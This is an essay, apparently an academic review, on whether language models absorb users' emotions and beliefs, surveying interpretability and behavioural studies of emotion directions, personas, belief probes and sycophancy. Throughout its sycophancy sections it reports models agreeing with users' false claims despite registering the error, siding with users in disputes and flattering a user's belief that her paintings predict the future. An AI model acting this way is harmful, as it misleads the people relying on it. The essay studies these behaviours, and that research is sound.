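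In most conversations, a sad message gets a sympathetic reply, so it is hard to tell whose emotion a reading reflects. The researchers wrote eight messages that the assistant should answer in a different mood from the user's. One user has put all his retirement savings into a cryptocurrency a coworker recommended. Another has had sharp chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing. The researchers compared the readings near the end of the user's message with those at the last token before the reply. The two sets were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. In all eight cases, the "loving" direction was more active just before the reply than near the end of the user's message.

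The readings just before the reply also predicted the reply's emotional tone, with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the readings at the end of the user's message. So the network seems to prepare an emotion for the assistant instead of continuing with the user's. The 0.59 correlation could reflect some influence from the user's mood, but a reply that talks about the user's feelings would also produce a correlation. The test used only eight messages, chosen so that the two speakers' emotions would differ, so it shows that the network can separate them but doesn't establish that it always does.

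The researchers had a model write dialogues in which a human and an AI each had a randomly chosen emotion, such as an excited human talking to a melancholy assistant. They then computed separate directions for each speaker's emotion during each speaker's turns. The direction for the assistant's anger while the assistant speaks was very similar to the one for the human's anger while the human speaks. Likewise, the direction for the human's anger while the assistant speaks was similar to the one for the assistant's anger while the human speaks. But the directions for the present speaker's emotions were nearly perpendicular to those for the other speaker's. The pattern was the same when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

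The network therefore has one set of emotions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, rather than one for the assistant and one for the user. The assistant and user swap roles at each turn. This is a lot like Gordon's recentring, in which "I" comes to refer to someone else within the pretence. But it is also compatible with theory-theory, because a general model of conversation could have one slot for the speaker's emotion and one for the listener's, and fill them in by inference.

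The separation gives the assistant some protection. While the assistant is replying, the network represents the user's anger along a direction that has little to do with the one for the assistant's own anger, so a later computation can use one without picking up the other. However, directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular unless something makes them similar, so this result doesn't show that training pushed the two representations apart.

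A third person's emotions stay separate in another way. In texts where one person was calm and another was not, mentioning either one again activated that person's emotion in the later layers, while the other's stayed low. The researchers found no convincing sign that an emotion stays active for one character throughout a conversation. A probe trained to find such an emotion did well on their own dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded mostly to text with no clear emotional content. They suspect that the network stores these states with the earlier tokens and retrieves them through attention when they are needed, much as lookbacks retrieve a character's belief.

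One of their examples fits the division between speakers less neatly. A user writes that she feels great because she has taken some Tylenol and her pain is gone. When the dose is a dangerous 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the "terrified" direction becomes more active in the later layers, even over the user's own words. The user isn't terrified, so the network seems to represent the situation as frightening without attributing fear to her. This resembles Gordon's idea of facts that at first belong to nobody in particular.

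### The assistant inside the characters it plays

A user can also ask the assistant to speak as someone else. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that these characters have a good deal in common with the assistant. If the network built each character from scratch, little could carry over between a character and the assistant.

They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few "features" out of many thousands, because single features are often easier to interpret than raw activations. They sent emotional messages to Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, and had it reply as the default assistant or as one of four personas: a janitor called Jamy, an English teacher called Jane, a factory robot, and a dog called Poppy. They also had it write stories about other characters. To learn what a feature did, they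 strengthened or weakened it and had another language model describe how the output changed. They checked a sample of these descriptions by hand.

A group of features produced traits typical of the assistant, such as offering help or reassurance. These were active in 82% of the assistant's samples on average and in 57% of those with personas, but in at most 2.2% of stories. A feature for validating the user's feelings was active in nearly every sample with the assistant or a persona, including the dog persona. A feature for being Google's language model was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona, unlike a character in a story, is the assistant with something added. They confirmed the main findings on Llama-3.1-8B.

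Part of this shared core may come from the task rather than the speaker. The assistant and the personas were replying to an emotional user, while the story characters had no user to comfort. That could explain why the stories lacked features for comforting people, but it doesn't explain as easily why the dog had features for being an AI.

The result gives some support to the way Aoki and Kawahara rewrote their stories. Telling a model "You are working as a barista" probably involves some of what it uses to speak as the assistant. But the user is not a persona the assistant plays, and Danilov and colleagues did not look at which features are active when the network predicts the *user's* words. The user might be closer to a character in a story, and so have less in common with the assistant.

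They also identified what they call Immersive Simulation Mode, in which the model generates text from inside a character. In Gemma, they link it mainly to two features. One was active in 4.3% of samples with the default assistant, 45% with Jane, whose style is most like the assistant's, and at least 97.5% with the other personas and in stories. Strengthening these features made the writing more literary and gave the characters more depth, while weakening them made the model sound like an assistant describing how it would play the part.

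The mode sometimes came on when nobody had asked for role-play. The same feature was active in 23% of one set of user messages expressing stress and 16% of one set expressing anger. It was active more often when the emotion concerned the user or the assistant than when it concerned a third party. In these cases the assistant might use stage directions and theatrical wording.

In a small follow-up, another model played the user for ten turns, starting from 12 emotional messages or 12 neutral ones. With the emotional openings, Gemma entered the mode at once and stayed in it. Llama started at zero and reached the level typical of role-play by the fourth turn, although in three conversations it kept repeating refusals. Neither model entered the mode with neutral openings. The researchers had picked openings that already triggered the mode in Gemma, so the experiment doesn't measure how often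 ordinary users would trigger it.

An emotional user can make the assistant speak theatrically, but that is different from making it angry or stressed. An outburst may make the conversation look like a scene from a drama, as the underspecified-character account would predict. Evocative language from the user also made theatrical speech more likely, so some of the change could be imitation of her style.

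### What is true and what someone believes

Unlike emotions and manners of speaking, beliefs could carry over only if the network confused what someone thinks with what is true. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, trained probes on 12 models from the Llama-2 and Pythia families to test whether the two can be told apart. They followed each story, including Noor's, with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". One probe was trained to predict whether the statement was true, and another whether the character believed it.

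They call the first of these the model's own belief, though strictly it is the view of someone who knows the whole story. Probes for it were almost perfect from the early layers on, and reached 95% even in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. A model that small probably understands little of the stories, so the probe may rely on something simple, such as whether the statement matches the last change in the story. Probes for the character's belief only worked from the middle layers on, and did better in larger models, reaching around 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B. Further training on conversations raised their accuracy in Llama-2-7B by up to 29 percentage points.

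The probes for the character's belief were also more fragile. Adding ten random tokens before the statement, or a second statement from an unrelated story, lowered their accuracy, while the probes for the truth stayed at around 95% or above. The order of events would fit equally well with a simulator that starts from its own view and then adjusts it for the other person, or with a theorist who has to know what happened before working out what Noor missed.

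In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) varied a single verb and got a result that neither account predicts. They gave 17 open models 192 versions of stories in which one character moves an object while another is either present or away. Each model then completed a sentence saying either that the second character "thinks" the object is in some place or that she "goes to get" it from there. The table shows the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 at the end of its first phase of training.

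| The character | "goes to get" | "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| missed the move | 54.2% | 93.8% |
| saw the move | 89.6% | 18.8% |

When the verb was "thinks", the model usually picked the old place, even if the character had seen the object move and so knew where it was. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that writers tend to use "thinks" when someone is mistaken, since they could otherwise write "knows", and that the models have learned to associate "thinks" with false beliefs. The verb influences people in a similar way, but the gap between the two kinds of story is far larger in models.

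The researchers then computed a "think" direction in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 from the difference between the two wordings. For each scenario, they computed the direction using only the other scenarios. Adding the direction to the "goes to get" questions raised accuracy for characters who had missed the move and lowered it for those who had seen it. Subtracting it from the "thinks" questions did the opposite. A model can therefore pass a false-belief test partly because of a habit tied to one word, without simulating anyone or applying a theory of minds.

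This matters for other steering experiments, because steering a model away from the truth can look like improving its mind reading. Bortoletto and colleagues can rule this out because their steering raised the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model both when the character was mistaken (from 56% to 94%) and when she was right (from 84% to 97%). *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) tested only stories with mistaken characters, so its gains could come from steering the model away from the truth. Steering raised Gemma-3-4B's accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Chulo and Joshi also saw more activity on probes for emotional processes and concluded that emotional understanding drives success, but they didn't alter that activity on its own to test whether accuracy depended on it.

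### Imagining a person and falling back on a stereotype

Two methods based on telling a model to imagine being the other person raise its scores. We might expect this if models infer what others think by simulating them, but the gains may have more ordinary causes.

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2024) splits the task between two prompts. In the first, the model lists only the events that the character knows about. In the second, it answers the question from that shortened story. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 41% to 70.5% on one set of false-belief questions, and GPT-4's from 25.5% to 87.75% on another. These are old models, and GPT-4 already scored 89% on the first set without this method.

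The method is inspired by simulation theory, but it works by removing what the character doesn't know, so that the model cannot attribute its own knowledge to her. The second prompt doesn't ask the model to imagine being anyone. Wilf and colleagues also tried a single prompt that asked the model to list the events and then "Imagine you are" the character. This was much less effective, so deleting the information seems to have helped more than the instruction to imagine.

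*Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) starts the model's reply with "Let's put ourselves in [character]'s shoes" and has the model continue from there. On questions about the beliefs, wishes and feelings of people in conversations, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 54.9% to 67.5%, but that of the much larger Llama-3-70B only from 81.4% to 83.1%. Starting the reply with "Let's think step-by-step" instead raised the 8B model's accuracy to 64.0%, so most of its gain probably came from reasoning before answering.

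When the researchers put the same words about shoes in the prompt as an instruction, the smaller Llama did slightly worse than with no help. In a test that also included questions about what one person thinks another thinks, replacing the name with "others" cut accuracy from 62.8% to 29.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Perhaps the opening works mainly by keeping the model's attention on the right person.

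Neither group asked the model for its own view afterwards, as psychologists did with people who had imagined a friend.

A simulator should also be able to work out how someone will *change* her mind, by reasoning through new information from her point of view. Wali and Tayyab (2026) tested this in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, using data from America in One Room, a 2019 event at which 526 American voters answered a survey, received balanced briefings on policy, discussed them, and answered the survey again. They described each voter to a model by party, age, income and ten other attributes, and had the model answer as that voter, with and without the briefing. Five of the questions were about supporters of the other party, for example whether they were thinking clearly.

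| Respondent | Average change in hostility (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|
| Real voters | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 |

The real voters became slightly less hostile. GPT-5.1's simulated voters became more hostile, DeepSeek's barely changed, and the other three models' voters became less hostile by five to seven times as much as the real voters. When the questions named a party, GPT-5.1's voters became more hostile to their opponents but much less critical of their own side. Gemini's did roughly the reverse. Wali and Tayyab conclude that the models rely on stereotypes of partisans instead of reasoning from the briefing as a particular voter would.

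Some of the gap has other causes. The voters met in discussion groups and questioned experts, while the models only read the briefing. When the researchers replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as the history of pasta, hostility still fell by 0.75 points in both GPT-5.1 and Gemini. Evidently almost any added text can change these answers, so not all of Gemini's 1.36-point drop is a response to political information.

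Still, answering from a stereotype is much closer to applying a crude theory than to simulation. If a model were using its own reasoning to stand in for the voter's, its mistakes should resemble its own responses to the briefing when it isn't playing anyone. Comparing its answers as the voter with its own answers would test for simulation more directly than comparing either with real voters.

### Whether the shared parts let anything through

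Shared mechanisms are fairly well established for emotions, and for the assistant and the personas it plays, but not for reasoning about beliefs. The network keeps people apart by their role in the conversation and by retrieving each person's states when they become relevant. Nobody has yet shown in these experiments that a user's state becomes the assistant's own despite this separation.

The closest thing to a leak between the two speakers is a preference experiment in Anthropic's emotion study. The researchers had Claude choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities, and scored the activities with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Then they added an emotion direction to the network's activations at the words describing half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Since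 those words were in the user's message and the assistant made the choice, an emotion represented while the network reads the user's turn can affect the preferences the assistant states.

That is a possible route for carry-over, but not an example of it. The researchers added the emotion to the description of an activity, not to a user who had feelings about it, so the assistant may just have come to rate the activity as pleasant or unpleasant. Carry-over would be clearer if the network represented the *user* as loving an activity and the assistant came to prefer it, even though nobody had asked it to please her.

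Even then, it could be hard to tell carry-over from a reaction. The directions for the other speaker's emotion seem to partly represent how the present speaker might respond to it. If strengthening the direction for the user's anger made the assistant curt, the assistant might be sharing her anger or reacting to someone it represents as angry. It would help to test an emotion that people rarely answer with the same emotion. An assistant that became frightened along with a frightened user would be better evidence of carry-over than one that became cheerful along with a cheerful user.

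The probes of Bortoletto and colleagues offer some evidence that quarantine holds for beliefs. Their stories included many characters with false beliefs, and the probes for the truth were still almost perfect. If Noor's mistake had spread to the network's record of what was in the pitcher, those probes should have done worse. But Noor is a character who never speaks to the model, and her story states plainly what is in the pitcher. A user who insists on a mistake about something the model is less sure of is a much harder test of whether that record stays accurate.

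## Whether sycophancy comes from taking on the user's view

Sycophancy is the most obvious place to look for carry-over from simulating the user, because a sycophantic assistant asserts what its user believes. But an assistant can assert something without believing it, or come to believe it for reasons unrelated to simulating anyone.

### Three reasons to say that the capital is Sydney

Suppose a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks the assistant to confirm it, and the assistant does.

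The assistant may have taken on the user's belief. In that case, the network inferred that she thinks the capital is Sydney, but now represents this as true instead of as her opinion. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones would classify "the capital is Sydney" as true while the assistant wrote its reply. The assistant would also rely on the mistake in later tasks, such as addressing a letter to the federal parliament. This carry-over should depend on how fully the network represents her belief, whether or not she seems well informed.

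Alternatively, the assistant may be trying to please her. The probe would still classify the claim as false, but the network would also represent her as wanting agreement, and that would determine the reply. In that case, the assistant should say Canberra if she could not see the answer. A trained habit of agreeing would produce the same probe reading, but it might persist even when she could not see the answer, because a habit needn't involve any representation of what she wants.

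Or the assistant may treat her claim as evidence. People who name a capital are often right, so hearing "Sydney" should make Sydney somewhat more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(she says Sydney | it is the capital) / P(she says Sydney | it is not)

If the odds that Sydney is the capital started at 1 to 99, and people were ten times as likely to say "Sydney" if that were true as if it were false, her claim would raise the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. The assistant should still say Canberra, so if it says Sydney, it has given her claim too much weight. The probe's reading would shift towards "true", as it would with carry-over. But the shift would be larger for a better-informed speaker, and a textbook that made the same claim should shift the reading more than she does.

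A truth probe can therefore show whether the assistant is only pleasing the user. If the assistant's belief has really changed, varying the speaker's credibility can show whether the user's view carried over or the assistant weighed the evidence.

### Whether the network still registers the mistake

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Manay Pandey argues that models detect the user's mistake but agree anyway. Pandey ranked the attention heads (units that move information between tokens) in 12 open models by how differently they responded to true and false statements, then by how differently they responded to users with correct and incorrect opinions. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging statements on their own stayed at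 about 70%. The model could still tell true from false, but no longer used this to avoid agreeing with users' mistakes.

If models register the user's mistake even when they agree, they have not taken on the user's belief. However, Pandey's measurements average over prompts with mistaken users, whether or not the model agreed, and Gemma normally agreed with such users only 28% of the time. The averages therefore mostly describe cases in which it did not agree. To show that Gemma registers the mistake when it agrees, researchers would have to measure those cases separately.

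An overridden signal may also have causes other than a tendency to please the user. Pandey cites work by Halawi and colleagues, who gave models a few worked examples with wrong labels and then a new item to label. The middle layers computed the right label, but later layers replaced it with the wrong one that fitted the examples. There was no user to agree with, so the surrounding text alone can evidently outweigh an answer the model has computed correctly.

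How much of the change is hidden may vary between models. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested whether a reasoning model's activations reveal its drift towards the user's suggestion better than its written reasoning does. Probes on activations beat classifiers that saw only the text by 15.2 percentage points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but the text classifiers did better by 8.7 points in Falcon-H1R.

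### Claims from people the assistant has no reason to please

If assistants agree in order to please the user, they should be swayed much less by anyone else's opinion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested this on four recent models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra) and two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5). The researchers took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a sentence attributing a plausible wrong answer to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a textbook, several agreeing sources or a lookup tool.

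All of these sources changed some answers. Experts, textbooks and tools had much more influence than the user, and the user had somewhat more than an acquaintance. When the researchers described a source as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, the models followed it more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Yao and colleagues found the opposite with a professor and a user, but they tested smaller and mostly older open models.

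Carry-over doesn't easily explain why a source's record matters, because a poor record doesn't make a belief any less clear. The weak influence of the unreliable stranger in Yao and colleagues' experiment is hard to explain for the same reason. A defender of carry-over could say that quarantine is stricter for unreliable people, but then the network would be letting in beliefs according to their credibility, as in the evidence account.

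Shapira and colleagues also varied who would see the answer. In one condition, the model's reply would go to the user, who could respond. In the other, only a private grader would see it. In both, the researchers told the model that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim had about the same influence in each condition. The models hadn't ignored the instructions, because they answered questions about them and used them in a side task where the best choice depended on whether the user would receive the reply.

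This counts against the idea that assistants calculate what will please whoever is watching, but it counts less against the idea that they have a trained habit of agreeing. If training has made a model more likely to agree whenever a user states an opinion, the model may do so even when nobody will reward it. Such a habit may explain why assistants agree slightly more often with a user than with an acquaintance who seems no less reliable.

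To look for a common cause inside the network, the researchers turned to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise the loss ℓ, which is high when a response is improbable:

change in ℓ ≈ −w · ∂ℓ/∂w

A high score means that removing the weight should make the sycophantic answers less likely. From the model's billions of weights, the researchers excluded those that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring of the rest to zero.

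The pruned models gave in to users less often, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they also relied less on experts, textbooks and tools, even when those sources would have corrected a mistake. When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same as before. By comparison, choosing the sycophancy weights twice from different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%. Giving in to users and accepting claims from reliable sources therefore depend on many of the same weights, but not all.

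The researchers' figures for Llama suggest that this small model goes wrong by updating far too much on claims from both users and reliable sources, and barely distinguishing between them. Before pruning, when the model's first answer was wrong, a bare assertion of the correct answer by the user raised that answer's log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) by 5.91, and a claim from a reliable source raised them by 6.14. These increases multiply the odds by about 370 and 460 respectively. A source that is right nine times in ten on questions with four options would justify multiplying them by 27, if its errors were spread evenly across the wrong options.

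The evidence account best explains sycophancy about factual claims. It also implies a trade-off, because a model can become less sycophantic just by resisting all suggestions, including correct ones. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 78%. When a credible source took the same position, Opus adopted it in only 27% of cases and Sonnet in 98%. The suggested answer was right for half of these questions. Among instructions against sycophancy, those that reduced agreement with the user more also reduced agreement with reliable sources more.

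### What the model assumes the user is after

Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that the same weights are responsible for excessive praise or for taking the user's side in personal matters. Other studies also suggest that sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions can have different causes. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model had just given in to a user, either on a fact or on a matter of opinion. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one, where guessing gives 0.5. The two kinds looked much the same inside Gemma-3-12B, where a probe trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, but quite different inside Llama-3.1-8B, where the scores were 0.91 and 0.61.

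People who ask for personal advice often make no factual claim that could serve as evidence. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) propose in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* that models misjudge what the user wants in these cases. They elicited models' assumptions in two ways. In one, a model read a user's message and described its three most likely "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each. In the other, it scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as whether she was seeking emotional support, validation or information, whether she was right, and whether she knew more about the situation than the model did.

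For requests for personal advice, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the open-ended descriptions, appearing in 12% to 16% of them on average. For posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's descriptions and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a sample of ordinary chatbot requests, the most common phrases mostly concerned creative writing.

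A model's stated assumptions may have little to do with how it produces its replies, so Cheng and colleagues trained probes to predict the scores from two Llama models' activations as the models read each message. They then steered the models along the probes' directions at various strengths. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for emotional validation, vagueness, and acceptance of a doubtful premise.

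Weakening the models' assumptions that, for example, "the user is seeking emotional support" made the replies less validating and less vague. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help also reduced validation, and made the models slightly less likely to accept doubtful premises. For validation, nearly all the rank correlations between steering strength and score were above 0.79 in absolute value, so the scores rose or fell fairly steadily as the steering got stronger, though these correlations don't measure how much the scores changed. Unexpectedly, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the replies vaguer.

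Steering by assumptions lowered an automatic measure of reply quality by at most about 10% over the main range of strengths, while steering directly against sycophancy lowered it by more than 50% in the worst cases. But steering by assumptions had only weak and inconsistent effects on sycophancy about facts, which again suggests that this kind of sycophancy has a separate cause.

These results favour pleasing the user over carry-over as the explanation for sycophancy. The network represents what the user seems to want and the assistant supplies it, which it can do without sharing her view. Some of the nine dimensions fit the evidence account instead. Models that scored the user as more likely to be right were also more likely to accept her premises, with a correlation of 0.47. Cheng and colleagues caution that their directions might capture related features of the language. For example, a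 direction for "wants emotional support" may partly represent an emotional tone that the model then continues.

Cheng and colleagues also asked why models make these assumptions. When people judged what the writers of 50 Reddit posts were looking for, they chose reassurance or comfort in 68% of cases. When people imagined putting the same questions to an AI system, they expected reassurance or comfort in 54%. On statements written to hint at a wish for reassurance, the figures were 94% and 58%. They conclude that models have learned what people want from each other and don't account for what they want from AI. Part of the gap may instead arise because one group judged strangers' motives while the other reported its own expectations. The second group also still expected reassurance or comfort more than half the time, so a model that assumes a user wants this will often be right.

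### A model that thinks worse of its users

*Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports a case in which a model that more strongly assumed users want validation was not more sycophantic, which suggests that the assumption alone is not enough to produce sycophancy. The researchers trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on about 12,000 invented news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and similar documents about how people use AI. The documents described the same tasks for each copy but gave people different motives. In one set, people mostly used AI to help others, and in another they mostly used it to exploit them.

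Kumar and colleagues then gave the models 300 requests for advice. They elicited the models' assumptions about users with Cheng and colleagues' methods and used similar ratings for sycophancy. The copy that had read about exploitative users was more inclined than the others to assume that a user wanted validation instead of objectivity, but it scored lowest on all three kinds of sycophancy. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help her husband negotiate a discount on a car repair. The original model described her as unappreciated and seeking balance, while the distrustful copy described her as using the negotiation "as a tool for emotional leverage". The distrustful copy used words for manipulation, deception or advantage over others in 36% of its descriptions of users, and the other models used them in at most 8%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with another model,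 OLMo, the distrustful copy again scored lowest for validation and for accepting premises.

So a model that recognises that someone wants validation will provide it only if it is also disposed to give people what they want, or at least to think well of them. This qualifies Cheng and colleagues' account but does not refute it, because the models they steered were already disposed to help.

The result is a weaker test of carry-over. The distrustful model was less likely to take the user's side, but it also represented her as a schemer instead of someone with a fair complaint, so it may not have represented her view of the quarrel fully enough to absorb it. The training also raised the model's scores for traits such as narcissism and callousness, so it may have been less sycophantic simply because it was less kind.

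### Warmth and affection

Kindness seems to affect sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their content, then retrained five models on the result. The training therefore encouraged a warm tone without directly rewarding agreement. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

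The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on every set of questions. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. Since roughly 7 of those points appear even when the user states no false belief, only about 4 depend on the user stating one.

Sadness had a similar effect. When users said they were sad, the gap rose to 11.9 points, even when they gave no opinion on the trivia question and the assistant therefore had no belief to absorb. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. Perhaps a character who is busy comforting someone takes less care over facts.

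Retraining alone did not explain the increase in errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct replies, the error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Simply instructing those two models to be warm also raised their errors, though less consistently. Warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics. These results fit the idea that models learn agreement as part of a warm character. The training data that Yang and colleagues examined also suggested this.

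Researchers at Anthropic found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the emotion directions described earlier. In one conversation, a user said that their late grandfather communicated by flickering the lights. The "loving" direction was most active in the supportive opening of the reply and less active when the assistant gently questioned the idea. Steering towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

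In another test, a user believed her paintings predicted the future and was scared to paint disasters. Normally, Claude explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses, and suggested sealing a dated painting to test her predictions. With the "loving" direction strengthened, it praised her gift and encouraged her to paint sunrises and mended hearts.

Steering the model towards "afraid" made it harsher and had mixed effects on sycophancy. Fear is the emotion we would most expect the assistant to share if it agreed with this user because her state of mind had carried over. Agreement instead came with affection *for* the user, an emotion that complements hers. This is evidence against shared mood as the usual cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't show what the network represented as true. A truth probe could show whether the affectionate Claude had come to represent the predictions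 as real or was only being nice about them.

### Taking sides in a dispute

An assistant that hears only the user's side of a quarrel has some reason to favour the user, because it has no other evidence. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, removed this reason by always showing the model both sides in full. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates over washing up, with a first-person account from each party. They labelled one account as the user's side and the other as "their side", asked the model which side it would take, and then swapped the labels.

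Swapping which party is labelled as the user adds no evidence about who is right. But it changed the log-odds of siding with a given party by an average of 16.1 in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.3 in GPT-4.1, almost always in the user's favour for Qwen and usually for GPT-4.1. So treating claims as evidence cannot explain this kind of sycophancy. Simple carry-over from simulating the user doesn't explain it well either, because the model reads both parties' views in equal detail. For carry-over to explain the effect, the model would have to simulate the user more fully than her opponent, or keep her views less separate from its own. Part of the effect may come from the wording, since the models had to answer "You" or "Them" and may just favour the word "You".

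Asking the models to ignore which party was the user did not solve the problem. When Christian and Mazor told GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.9.

A parallel experiment about loans, promotions and similar decisions casts doubt on the view that models are good simulators. The researchers asked each model what it would have decided if it hadn't known a person's race and gender, then compared the answer with what it actually decided without that information. The average gap was 5.5 in Qwen and 9.2 in GPT-4.1, well above the gaps of 1.3 and 3.9 when the models knew the person's race and gender and answered normally. If a model could set aside an input and rerun its own decision-making, its own decisions should be the easiest for it to simulate. But people are bad at this too, and misjudge what they would have expected once they know how something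 turned out.

Christian and Mazor then gave each model the verdict of a "blinded" copy of itself that had seen the dispute with the parties labelled only by letters. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor take the difference to mean that the models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But a model that had sincerely taken on the user's view would also accept a verdict more readily when it favoured the user, so the difference doesn't show whether the sycophancy is knowing.

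Sycophantic replies also tend to leave out the other person in a conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on Reddit posts whose writers other users had voted to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Across two experiments, 1,604 people either read a reply to an imagined conflict or discussed a real one with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies felt more in the right and less willing to make amends. In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

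We would expect an assistant that had taken on the user's perspective to leave out the other person's side, because people in a quarrel often give little thought to it. But an assistant could also understand the other side and leave it out to reassure the user, just as a defence lawyer leaves out the prosecution's case while knowing it well. The researchers had also set up one version of the chatbot to be sycophantic, so the omission may result from how they did so.

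Researchers could test whether the assistant has taken on the user's perspective or merely served it by asking it, later in the same conversation, to brief a neutral mediator on what the other person probably thinks. The briefing should be slanted towards the user if the assistant has taken on her perspective, and as fair as one from a non-sycophantic assistant that had read the same messages if it was only serving her. Until someone runs such a test, service to the user is the better explanation for the omission, because the steering experiments already support it.

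### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these studies changes the network's representation of the user's *belief* while holding fixed how reliable she seems and what she seems to want. An experiment that did so would distinguish between the explanations. Researchers would start with questions that a model can answer correctly but on which it often agrees with a user's false claim. Keeping the wording the same, they would edit the activations so that the network represented the user as unreliable, as wanting to be corrected, or both. Finally, they would erase its representation of her belief.

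| Edit to the activations | Belief taken on | Pleasing the user | Claim treated as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to be corrected | Still agrees | Stops agreeing | Still agrees |
| She is usually wrong | Still agrees | Still agrees | Mostly stops agreeing |
| Both | Still agrees | Stops agreeing | Mostly stops agreeing |
| Both, and her belief erased | Stops agreeing | Stops agreeing | Mostly stops agreeing |

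Of the three, only carry-over predicts that agreement will survive both edits and end when the researchers erase her belief. A trained habit of agreeing might also survive the edits, so they would need a truth probe too. If the model agreed out of habit, the probe should still classify her claim as false.

Researchers could use Cheng and colleagues' probes for validation-seeking and for how much the user knows to make the first two edits. The last edit is harder because they would first have to find a representation of the user's belief that the network uses, then change it without changing the network's representation of the facts. In the small experiment on Qwen3-8B described earlier, researchers could use probes to detect a user's belief in the activations, but steering along the same direction had no reliable effect on the replies.

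## Whether long conversations pull the assistant towards the user

An assistant that gives in to one false claim may be back to normal by its next reply. Long conversations are better for finding lasting changes, because the network has much more information about the user to represent. Researchers have found plenty of persona drift, in which the assistant moves away from its usual persona during a conversation. But this drift is evidence of carry-over only if the assistant moves towards the user.

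Suppose one user is grieving and another is convinced that AI is conscious. If users' states carry over to the assistant, it should become more like whichever user it is talking to. On the rival explanations, it could become the same character in both conversations, perhaps a soulful confidant who resembles neither user.

A fair test therefore needs at least two users. Let u_A describe user A's opinions, mood or manner, let a_A describe the assistant after talking to A, and let a_B describe the same assistant after an equally long conversation with user B. If d is the distance between two such descriptions, the pull towards A is

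d(a_B, u_A) − d(a_A, u_A)

The pull is zero if the assistant ends up in the same place with both users, and positive if talking to A leaves it closer to A than talking to B does. Carry-over should produce a positive pull, but so would copying users' wording or a learned tendency to agree with people.

### Drift along the Assistant Axis

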